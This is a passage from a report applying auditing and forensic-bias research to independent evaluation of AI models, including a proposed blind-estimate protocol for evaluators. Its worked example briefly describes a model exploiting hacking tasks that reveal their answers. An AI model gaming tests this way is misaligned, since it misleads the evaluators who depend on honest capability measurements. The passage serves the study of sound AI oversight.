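*Blind to the Truth?* reports a similar result from 467 participants, who scored an alleged victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Background information about the case did not affect the scores, whether participants saw it before or after scoring. It strongly biased their credibility judgments, and delaying it until after scoring again did not reduce the bias.

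Critics of the first trial argued that LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant details. They also objected that participants learned the correct score, which experts never do in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that forensic psychologists often can't avoid irrelevant information, because they have to read the whole file. They accept that they tested only sequencing, not other parts of LSU-E such as documenting each change, and that future trials should use experts.

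Because the feedback meant that everyone started the final assessment from the correct score, the trial could not show whether blind scoring produces better scores. It found that participants who had already made a blind judgment could not resist biasing information that arrived later. An AI evaluator who makes a blind estimate and then reads the system card may be no better protected. Publishing the blind estimate is still useful, because readers can then compare it with the final one.

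In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) had fingerprint examiners and students compare fingerprints and shoe prints after receiving varying amounts of information about the case. The trial included both matching and non-matching prints, so it could measure how well participants told them apart. Withholding the information had no effect. The examiners were better than the students at recognizing both matching and non-matching fingerprints, but no better with shoe prints. Withholding the case information could not have helped if it did not bias anyone, so the trial doesn't show that blinding fails where bias is strong.

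Such results also depend on how researchers measure performance. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* shows that the choice of task, case materials and statistical measure can greatly change conclusions about examiners.

Experts may also disagree about the right order for reviewing evidence. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a case of alleged abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript, and also leave the suspect's statement until last. Those who favored the recording called it the original and most accurate evidence, while some others feared that the child's visible emotion would bias them. AI evaluators could disagree similarly about a model's chain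 of thought, which is closer to raw evidence than a developer's summary but may contain a persuasive account of the model's own behavior.

Many experts doubt that they need such procedures. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* surveyed more than 400 forensic scientists in 21 countries. Most agreed that bias is a problem in their field, but few thought it affected them themselves, and many believed that willpower alone could prevent it. In *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, Stephens and Neal (2026) plan to have about 600 licensed evaluators try a digital version of LSU-E on mock cases. They will study how the evaluators prioritize information and how usable the toolkit is, but those results alone would not show whether the toolkit improves the evaluators' judgments.

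### Arguing against the figure

Evaluators who have already seen a figure can still consider reasons it might be wrong. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this technique, called consider-the-opposite, on 60 German car experts. A researcher posing as a customer showed each expert a used car and suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Some of the experts had to give reasons against the suggested value before making their own estimates, which considerably reduced the suggestion's influence.

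The technique reduced the influence of both high and low values, so it did more than make the experts suspicious of high prices. That counts in its favor, but people who are less influenced by a suggested figure are not necessarily more accurate. The researchers based the technique on the theory of selective accessibility, reasoning that looking for facts against a figure would balance the facts supporting it. If that theory is wrong, the technique could still work for other reasons.

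Auditors can also look for weaknesses in their own test before they know its result. Auditors whom Glover and colleagues asked to do this placed less trust in a weak test that agreed with the client, while the same request made no difference to students' ratings. The study included students partly to check whether the request simply signalled that everyone should give a lower rating, and their unchanged ratings suggest that it did not. A trial that also included a strong test would show whether auditors who list weaknesses still trust good evidence.

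Negative framing changes the wording of the claim under review. Fukukawa and Mock (2010), in *Does Assertion Framing Affect Professional Skepticism?*, gave 61 American audit seniors a case about the money that customers owed to a toolmaker. About half of the seniors judged positive claims, such as that the balance was fairly presented, and the rest judged the negative versions. Each senior divided 100% between belief that the claim was true, belief that it was false, and an undecided remainder. The averages for the overall balance were:

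| | Belief that the balance was wrong | Belief that it was fair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before audit evidence, positive wording | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| Before audit evidence, negative wording | 28% | 13% | 60% |
| After audit evidence, positive wording | 19% | 52% | 30% |
| After audit evidence, negative wording | 32% | 31% | 37% |

The negative wording increased the seniors' belief that the accounts were wrong even before they saw any audit evidence, so it seems to have changed their starting belief more than how well they read the evidence. People may also lean toward whichever claim they are asked to judge, and if so, the negative wording just replaces one anchor with another. Fukukawa and Mock call the result enhanced skepticism, but they did not compare sound accounts with misstated ones, so the result shows only that doubt increased. An AI evaluator who asks whether a model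 is *not* safe could similarly become more worried about every model.

In 2015 Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley, Kathryn Kadous and Donald Young prompted some auditors to adopt a deliberative mindset and weigh both sides before deciding. All the auditors then evaluated a complex estimate that was unreasonable given other information in the case. Those in the deliberative mindset were better at identifying the problem and made more use of the contradictory information.

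Greater doubt alone could have led the auditors to reject the estimate, but it would not explain why they used more of the relevant evidence. The result is therefore better evidence that they can tell sound figures from unsound ones than a higher risk rating would be. A matching case with a reasonable estimate would test whether the same auditors also accept sound figures.

David Plumlee, Brett Rixom and Andrew Rosman, also in 2015, trained auditors to monitor and direct their own thinking, a skill called metacognition. They first learned divergent thinking, in which they generated many possible explanations for an unusual pattern in the accounts. They then learned convergent thinking, in which they tested those explanations against the facts and eliminated any that didn't fit. Auditors with both kinds of training were more likely to think of the correct explanation and to choose it.

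This is among the stronger results for discrimination because the auditors had to identify a particular cause, and suspicion alone would not have helped them tell which explanation was right. The training also suits cases where an evaluator's test disagrees with the developer's. Before accepting the first explanation that closes the gap, the evaluator could list possible faults in both tests, including faults that would widen it.

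### Training, selection and accountability

General training in cognitive bias can have lasting effects. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments, one of which covered anchoring, to test a single training session. Participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that gave them feedback on their biased choices and let them practise. The game reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% at both times.

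Those participants were not auditors, and the measures were questions designed to detect the biases covered in the training. In a later experiment, 290 graduate students played the game before or after analyzing a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that their initial hypothesis favored. This shows that the training can carry over to another task, but the better choice in the case was also the cautious one, so greater caution could have produced the same result.

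Organisations could instead select people who are already skeptical. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, used Hurtt's scale of trait skepticism to predict recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information. In two experiments, 253 experienced auditors from a large German firm received the same good and bad news about a financially distressed company in different orders and judged whether it would survive the next year.

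In the first experiment, 161 auditors updated their estimates after each of four pieces of news. Those who received the good news last became 8.4 percentage points more optimistic overall, while those who received it first and the bad news last became 4.0 points more pessimistic. Order alone made a difference of 12.4 points. The difference was 16.5 points among auditors who scored low on the traits most relevant to examining evidence, and 7.6 points among those who scored high.

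The statistical support for a link between auditors' skepticism and recency bias is weak. The total score on Hurtt's skepticism scale did not significantly predict recency bias (p = 0.185), and the evidence-related part of the scale was only marginally significant (p = 0.087). Auditors' experience in the client's industry was a clearer predictor (p = 0.030).

In the second experiment, 92 auditors saw eight pieces of news before giving a final estimate. More skeptical auditors reported more effort, and more effort was associated with less recency bias, though again only marginally. The more skeptical auditors also became more optimistic about the company, so they were not simply more doubtful, which fits the neutral idea of skepticism behind Hurtt's scale. But estimates that depend less on the order of the news are not necessarily more accurate, and the effects are too uncertain to justify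 choosing evaluators by questionnaire.

The finding on recency also complicates the case for sequential unmasking. Holding back a developer's figure prevents it from becoming the first anchor but makes it the last thing the evaluator learns, so an evaluator with recency bias would give it too much weight. Koch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which documentation requirements reduced this bias, which is a reason to make evaluators write down why they change an estimate.

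Accountability means that people expect to justify themselves to someone else. Under outcome accountability, a supervisor judges whether an auditor's conclusion was right, and under process accountability, the supervisor judges whether the auditor used a sound method to reach it. In 2015 Sarah Kim and Ken Trotman compared the two and found that process accountability produced more skeptical judgments. More skepticism does not show that auditors were better at telling reliable evidence from unreliable evidence. But process accountability has a practical advantage for AI evaluation, because a supervisor can review an evaluator's method immediately, while whether a model was dangerous may take years to learn or never be known.

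Results from students may not carry over to professionals. In 1993 Jane Kennedy found that accountability reduced recency bias in business students, but the auditors in that experiment showed no recency bias to reduce. Koch and colleagues did find the bias in auditors when they used a longer and more complex case, so they suggest that Kennedy's task was too simple for the auditors.

Of these methods, only the bias training has evidence of a benefit lasting months. Fukukawa and Mock tested their auditors in a single session, as did Koch and colleagues, so their experiments can't show how people would behave over a long assessment.

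### A protocol for blind estimates

An evaluator could combine several of these techniques. Suppose a team wants to know how many of 40 hacking tasks a new model can complete at least once in ten attempts. The developer has already run the same tasks and put its result in a draft system card. The team could proceed as follows:

1. One member acts as case manager and receives everything from the developer. The case manager passes on what the others need to run the test, such as the model version, the available tools and any known software faults, and holds back scores and conclusions.
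2. The others write down how they will run and score the test, and list its weaknesses before seeing any results.
3. They run the test, and each records a best estimate, a range and a level of confidence without consulting the others. They then agree on a team estimate.
4. The case manager stores the estimate with a time stamp so that nobody can alter it.
5. The team opens the system card and logs every change to the estimate, with its size, its reason and the evidence behind it. They also log information that they considered but that did not change the estimate.
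6. A colleague who has not seen the developer's score reviews any large change to a confident estimate.
7. The team publishes the blind estimate, the final estimate and as much of the log as confidentiality allows.

The team has time for only three attempts at each task. The model completes 18 tasks, and the team estimates that it would complete 22, or 55%, in ten attempts. The system card reports 12 tasks, or 30%. The log might then look like this:

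| What the team learned | Change | Estimate | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind estimate | – | 55% | The team's own test |
| The card says that some tasks reveal the answer. The transcripts show that the model used this in two of them | −5 points | 50% | A fact the team checked |
| A second look at the failures finds one task in which the testing software crashed. The model completes it in a new run | +2.5 points | 52.5% | A fact the team checked |
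| The developer stopped each attempt after a tenth of the time that the team allowed | None | 52.5% | Explains part of the gap, but a real attacker would not have this limit |
| The developer has worked with the model for months | −5 points | 47.5% | Trust in the developer |

The final estimate of 47.5% is 7.5 points below the blind one. Facts the team checked account for a net drop of 2.5 points, and trust in the developer accounts for the other 5. A reader who saw only the final estimate could not tell how much each contributed.

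The log also shows a doubtful decision. After the team checked the facts, its estimate was 22.5 points above the developer's figure. It then lowered its estimate by 5 points, which gave the developer's figure a weight of about 0.22. That weight would be justified if both estimates were right on average, their errors were unrelated, and the developer's errors had 3.5 times the variance of the team's. But the team had just learned that the developer's time limit probably made its result too low. The colleague who reviews the change should ask why the team moved toward a figure it had good reason to think was biased.

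Reviewing the failures a second time provides balance, because the system card drew attention to a fault that had made the model look too capable. The second review takes extra time but can reveal errors the developer has no reason to mention.

### What the protocol costs

Blind estimation uses up scarce time and staff. If four people have five days of access and spend the first three on the blind stage, the case manager accounts for three of that stage's 12 person-days and can review documents but can't help make the estimate. That leaves two days to compare results with the developer's and investigate differences. With only two or three days of access, the team might have to choose between a blind estimate and a thorough test.

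Withholding too much information could also make the test worse. Developers often know which prompts, tools and settings bring out a model's best performance, and evaluators without that knowledge may underestimate a dangerous ability. The case manager should pass on technical advice early, even though it may hint at the result. For example, if a developer recommends a special safeguard for the hacking tests, evaluators may guess the model did well on them. The team can record what information it had when it made the estimate, so readers can judge how blind the estimate was.

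Strict limits on revisions could be dangerous for the same reason. Suppose the team's blind estimate was 20% and the developer then supplied transcripts in which the model completed 30% of the tasks. If the transcripts were genuine and the model had not cheated, the blind estimate was too low, and the team should raise it at once, however confident it had been. A developer's failure to get a model to complete a task is weaker evidence, because someone else might succeed. Downward revisions to capability estimates therefore need closer review than upward ones.

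The blind estimate can also become an anchor. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and then tended to keep it as their final one. An evaluator who has signed and stored an estimate may also be reluctant to change it, particularly if the log makes every change look like an admission of error. Supervisors can reduce this pressure by judging evaluators on their reasons for revising rather than on how few revisions they make.

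Blinding evaluators to the developer's scores is easiest before a model's release, while the system card is still private. After release, evaluators are likely to have seen the main scores in the news. Embedded evaluators may hear the scores from the developer's staff long before any formal test, so they would need to record their estimates early in their stay or ask colleagues outside the company to make them. A reviewer of a risk report has to read the developer's safety argument, but could first read the underlying test results and write down a conclusion.

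## Experiments on who pays the auditor and what doubt costs

Blind estimates and training can help auditors judge a client's figure, but auditors must also be willing to report what they find. A client who dislikes the result can hire another auditor, and a superior may resent time spent on a false alarm. Researchers can rarely change these incentives in a real audit market. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did so in a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

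### Pollution auditors whom the plants chose and paid

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment's category hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons each year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. The regulator could close a polluting plant or have its electricity cut off.

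In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the audits too inaccurate to act on and barely reviewed them.

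Duflo and colleagues measured the inaccuracy by having engineering colleges make unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat the auditors' measurements. At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, and that 73% of readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

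The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a figure just under the limit than to measure a clean plant properly. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run more cleanly that day, but that would not explain why the auditors reported fewer very low readings.

### What the new system changed

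The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment:** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment:** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Other plants reported paying their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average.
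- **Back-checks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

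Near the end of the second year, the researchers compared audits with back-checks under both systems. The approximate results across all pollutants were:

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants under the new system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

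The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some auditors evidently still made them. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

These totals do not show whether auditors identified the right plants, because auditors who passed some dirty plants and failed an equal number of clean ones would also produce a small difference. Such errors seem unlikely here, since measuring pollution requires little judgment once an auditor takes the sample. The same incentives might improve AI evaluation less, because evaluators can work honestly and still misjudge what a test result means.

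Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Over the whole experiment, firms that worked under both reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system than at plants that hired them directly.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of those plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

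The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The regulator ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was more than ten times over. Honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where plants expected punishment. An honest AI assessment might have less effect, because the developer usually decides what to do about it.

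### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and had too few plants to test each separately. They also doubt that any of the three would work alone. Auditors who received more money but faced no checks could keep the extra and invent readings as before. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again. With random assignment alone, the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

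The pay for accuracy began a year later, so its timing provides some evidence of a separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began. Reports for the other plants showed no such jump. But the researchers did not randomly assign the payments, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

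There is also tentative evidence that back-checks alone make auditors report more accurately. Late in the study, the engineering colleges visited some plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors whose clients had recently been visited reported more accurately at such plants, apparently because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

Transluce refused a fee from OpenAI, but this resembles only one part of the Gujarat system. OpenAI still chose Transluce and approves the staff it sends. To reproduce the other parts, an outside body would have to choose the evaluator and have a second organisation rerun a random sample of the evaluator's tests.

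### How a client relationship affects private judgment

Many of Gujarat's auditors probably knew their readings were false. Other auditors might sincerely come to share a client's view, and rewarding honesty would do little for people who already believe they are being honest. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this shift "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

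Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for such effects in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from a Big Four firm judged five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined they were the company's auditor, and the others imagined they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's approved them 21% of the time. The company's auditors also gave valuations of their own that were somewhat more favorable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

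These cases had no clear right answers, so the experiment cannot show which group judged better. The auditors were also unusually wary. Their consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Asking auditors for their own valuation before rather than after they judged the company's accounts made no significant difference. This is some evidence that estimating first does not remove a bias that comes from the auditor's role.

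The second experiment measured what people privately believed. Its 112 participants, who were not auditors, negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and two agents, one advising each side. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the researchers their own estimates of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million.

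Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered their estimates by $0.1 million.

How agents were paid had no significant effect on these private estimates. They received a fixed fee, a share of their client's gains, or a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. Agents hoping for future business did give different advice. Only 17% fully endorsed their client's valuation, compared with about half of the other agents. Most of the changes they suggested would have favored their client even more, so the lower endorsement rate was hardly a sign of independence.

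In the third experiment, all the agents received a fixed fee. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. The agents' private estimates again favored their clients, and closer contact made no significant difference. Only 25% of the agents came within $1.5 million of the experts' valuation, although 57% had bet that they would.

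These experiments had fewer than twenty agents in each pay or contact group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The contact was also only a few minutes of conversation, which is weak evidence about the effects of working in the same office for months. The agents were advocates before they had to be impartial, whereas an auditor should be impartial throughout, so the results may apply best to organisations that help a developer with its research and also assess its models.

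More recent evidence suggests that how auditors are paid can matter when a client applies pressure. In *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure*, Das, Chong and colleagues (2025) gave 95 experienced auditors, mostly American audit managers, a case in which the client's inventory had lost value. Before negotiating with the client, the auditors considered how large a write-down to require. The researchers varied how openly the client pressed for a smaller write-down, and whether partners at the audit firm shared in the profits of the whole firm or only their own division.

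Auditors in the divisional scheme were more willing to waive the correction under open pressure than those in the firm-wide scheme. A single client contributes a larger share of a division's profits than of the whole firm's, so losing it would cost the partners more. The auditors in the experiment had no real client to lose, so it is hard to know how much they would concede in practice. An evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its model access could face similar pressure, even if the developer pays it nothing.

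### When an investigation finds nothing

Auditors' own superiors can also discourage skepticism. Most warning signs have innocent explanations, so auditors who investigate them often spend time and annoy the client without finding a misstatement. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that supervisors rated these auditors lower than equally skeptical auditors who had found a misstatement. This "outcome effect" occurred even when supervisors agreed that the investigation had been appropriate, and junior auditors expected it.

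Several ways of removing the effect have failed. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, reviews the 2016 study and a 2018 follow-up. Supervisors did not reward fruitless investigations even if the auditor had obtained approval beforehand or had recorded skepticism as the reason for going over budget. It also did not help if the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, was likely to protect the auditors from the costs.

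Marshall, Mullis and colleagues reproduced the difference in ratings in two experiments with practising auditors but interpret it differently. They separated the effects of investigating, finding a misstatement and going over budget. Supervisors gave extra credit to auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalise those who investigated and found nothing, even when they went over budget.

Researchers need to know how supervisors rate auditors who do not investigate, as well as those who do. Suppose a supervisor would give an auditor who ignores a warning sign 6 out of 10, and one who investigates and finds a misstatement 8. One warning in ten leads to a misstatement. If an investigation that finds nothing earns a 5, auditors who investigate average 5.3 (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 5) and would do better to ignore the warning. If it earns a 6, they average 6.2 and gain slightly by investigating.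 Successful investigations earn higher ratings than fruitless ones in both cases, so that comparison alone cannot show whether auditors gain by investigating.

Marshall and colleagues' results are closer to the second case, in which the auditor loses only time and effort by investigating. Auditors could still investigate less if they wrongly expect a penalty.

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that rewarding auditors for investigations that find nothing can backfire. The researchers told 112 audit seniors that they had appropriately investigated something earlier in an audit, at some cost, and found no misstatement. Half had received a good evaluation for this and half a middling one. All then reviewed sales figures that conflicted slightly, moderately or severely with other information about the business, such as a fall in the number of customers.

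The seniors who had received the good evaluation were less likely to investigate further. They seem to have seen the reward as luck that was unlikely to happen again, so they avoided another risk. The reward also made their actions less sensitive to the strength of the evidence. They recognised that the more severe conflicts were more suspicious, but were no more likely to act on them, and were less willing to tell their manager about a severe one.

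NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes two further experiments from the same project. In the first, a reward again made 36 professional auditors less likely to follow up a warning sign, but made 52 graduate students more likely to do so. The researchers conclude that auditors learn on the job not to expect such rewards. In the second, some of 71 accounting students were told that their supervisor consistently supported skepticism, even when it found nothing. This produced a larger increase in how often they identified and investigated warning signs. Practising auditors who have learned to distrust rewards might respond less.

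Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also surveyed 127 audit supervisors. Those who expected their own superiors to reward them for a subordinate's fruitless investigation rated such investigations higher. The researchers recommend training auditors on cases without misstatements, because firms usually train them on cases that contain one. Such training would also give auditors practice in clearing sound accounts.

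An AI evaluation team with one week of access faces a similar choice when a transcript looks suspicious. If someone spends two days on it and finds a harmless software fault, a manager may regret the lost time. The manager could reduce hindsight bias by recording, before anyone knows the answer, whether the transcript seems worth two days.

### How clients respond to skeptical auditors

In 2009 Mark Nelson warned that too much skepticism could create ill will among clients. *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will* (Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with people who had dealt with auditors at work. In the first experiment, 137 online participants imagined being a manager at a company that makes computer processors. An auditor questioned the value of the company's older inventory, and the manager would lose a bonus if the auditor insisted on a write-down.

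All participants received the same seven questions. Some learned that the auditor was asking far more questions than in previous years, and others learned that it was asking far fewer. On a scale from 6 to 54, average ill will was 27.2 among those who thought the auditor was asking more and 22.2 among the others.

Some of the more skeptical auditors began by apologising for the inconvenience, explaining that auditing standards required the questions, or complimenting the manager's understanding of the company. Only the compliment significantly reduced ill will, to 22.2. That result is fragile because a test of all the approaches together found no significant difference.

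The participants could then send the auditor up to ten documents, waiting 15 seconds for each one. Those with more ill will sent slightly fewer, with a five-point increase in ill will corresponding to about 0.2 fewer documents. Skepticism may have reduced the evidence sent by causing ill will, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a second experiment, with 183 people, ill will was not significantly related to the number of documents sent. In both experiments, participants with more ill will were more likely to recommend changing auditors.

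The second experiment also varied whether the company's evidence supported its valuation. When it did, greater skepticism raised average ill will from 21.4 to 26.4. When it did not, skepticism hardly affected ill will, apparently because participants thought the auditor's doubts were reasonable. If developers react the same way, an evaluator who doubts every claim equally will cause the most resentment where the claims are sound. An evaluator who can tell weak claims from strong ones could keep questioning the weak ones with less harm to the relationship.

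The participants were imagining their roles and had little to lose, so the experiments are a weak guide to how much evidence a real company would withhold. Apollo Research and Transluce can report OpenAI's refusals, which gives the company a reason not to refuse openly. The evaluators would find it harder to show that staff had answered slowly or volunteered less information.

### The case for choosing and keeping an auditor

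Auditors who depend on clients can still have good reasons to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may restrain auditors more in markets with a few large firms, even when clients choose their own auditors. They also mention some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they say recent American history suggests that even a very concentrated market does not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

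AI evaluators also depend on their reputations, but reputation gives them less reason to be careful when outsiders cannot see the evidence and may never learn that an assessment was wrong. A reputation for leniency can even benefit an auditor, as in Gujarat, where it could bring in more clients. An AI evaluator similarly needs developers to keep granting it access, but it also needs the public to consider it rigorous.

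Random assignment can also leave auditors without the knowledge they need. A pollution auditor makes much the same measurements at every plant, but Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor has to learn each client's books, so assignments of more than a year may work better in financial auditing. AI evaluators have to learn a developer's software, monitoring systems and internal terms. A randomly chosen team could spend much of a six-week assessment learning these, or lack the expertise to test for biological risks.

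An assigning body could choose at random from evaluators with the right expertise and keep them in place for several years. This would give them time to learn how the company works, but also to become close to its staff. Evidence on such long relationships comes mainly from records of real audits.

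## Archival and interview studies of auditors at work

Researchers study real audits through interviews, regulators' files and audit firms' own records, which show what auditors do when their decisions have consequences. These sources provide weaker evidence about causes than experiments do, because firms do not assign auditors to clients at random and researchers often cannot tell whether the clients' accounts were correct.

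### Checking management's model piece by piece

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as the current value of a business it bought years ago. American rules let auditors test an estimate in several ways. They can test the company's process by evaluating its methods, data and assumptions, as PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) describes. They can also make their own estimate or check the company's against events after the date of the accounts.

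Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about auditing complex estimates. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to test the details of management's estimate, and described verifying its elements one at a time. Such an auditor might trace a growth rate to the company's budget and recalculate the result without asking whether a company that is closing shops will grow at all. The auditors said they sometimes failed to notice that an estimate conflicted with the company's other data or with outside conditions. They also relied too much on specialists to identify and challenge the critical assumptions.

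Griffith and colleagues attribute these problems to auditing standards and firm policies that emphasise verifying management's model, and to the way firms divide the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists. Checking item by item works well for accounts with little uncertainty, but firms extended it to estimates, where it probably works less well. The way regulators inspect audits reinforces this practice. On this account, the procedures hinder even auditors who want to be skeptical, so better motives alone would not help much.

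This task is the closest in auditing research to reviewing a developer's risk report. The developer chooses the argument's structure, the assumptions and most of the evidence, and the reviewer receives a ready-made set of claims to check. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report graded the claims one by one, although METR also asked for information that was not in the report. As in auditing, knowledge is divided among specialists, and those who can judge a biology test may know little about how a company monitors its models.

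Suppose a safety argument needs five assumptions to hold, and a reviewer considers each one 90% likely. Each would probably pass a separate check. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59% (0.9⁵). If either all five hold or none do, it is 90%. A reviewer who checks them separately never has to work out which case applies, and may not notice an assumption that the developer left out.

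Interviews can show how auditors describe their work, but not how often testing management's process lets a misstatement through. This approach may also be sensible when only management has the data for an estimate. But the experiments by Joe and colleagues and by Maksymov and colleagues point to the same neglect of assumptions, so it is less likely that Griffith and colleagues' 24 auditors were unusual.

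### Failings cited in fraud cases

Beasley and colleagues (2013) studied the failings that regulators cite when auditors miss a fraud. Accounting Today's *Study Examines Role of Auditors in Financial Fraud* reports that they found 87 sanctions against auditors in US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fraud investigations from 1998 to 2010. The SEC faulted auditors for gathering too little evidence in 73% of cases, for a lack of professional care in 67% and for too little skepticism in 60%. In 54%, the auditors had not obtained adequate evidence about what management told them.

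These categories overlap, and the SEC cited all three of the most common failings in 42 cases. An auditor who accepts a client's inventory report without testing it has gathered too little evidence, and the SEC can also call that a lack of skepticism. The SEC made its judgments after the fraud had come to light, when the warning signs were easier to see. The 60% figure therefore measures how often the SEC judged that auditors lacked skepticism, which may differ from how often a lack of skepticism caused the failure.

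A bigger problem is selection, since the record includes only cases where something went wrong. About 9,500 companies and other entities file accounts with the SEC each year, so there was roughly one sanction for every 1,400 annual filings. The record does not show how many of the other auditors were equally trusting. If 20% of all audits lacked skepticism, compared with 60% of those that led to sanctions, an audit without skepticism would be six times as likely to lead to a sanction as one with it, but if the overall share were also 60%, the two would be equally likely to lead to one.

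The SEC's choice of cases adds further selection, since it may favor those it can prove. Depending on the study, it found audit violations in 17% to 39% of the fraud cases it investigated. Some cases also have little to do with how auditors weigh evidence. An earlier study of enforcement from 1987 to 1997, described in the Journal of Accountancy, began with 56 cases. In 11 of them, no audit took place or someone without an accounting licence posed as the auditor.

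Researchers could reduce the selection problem by comparing each failed audit with a similar one that held up. Studies of AI assessments would need the same comparison, because researchers could learn little about evaluators' methods by looking only at assessments that later proved wrong.

### What inspectors find in ordinary audits

The PCAOB inspects audits whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Part I.A, its most serious category of deficiency, covers audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest totals, from inspections of 780 audits at 143 firms. The table combines these totals with figures from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook,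 2026).

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Other American firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |

Auditors' testing of management's estimates and company data remains a weak point. Ho and Flook report that the most common serious deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025 concerned testing estimates and testing the data or reports that the auditors used as evidence. In a global survey of audit regulators, estimates were also among the areas with the most findings, and inspectors found at least one significant deficiency in 292 of 836 audits of listed companies (35%), according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*.

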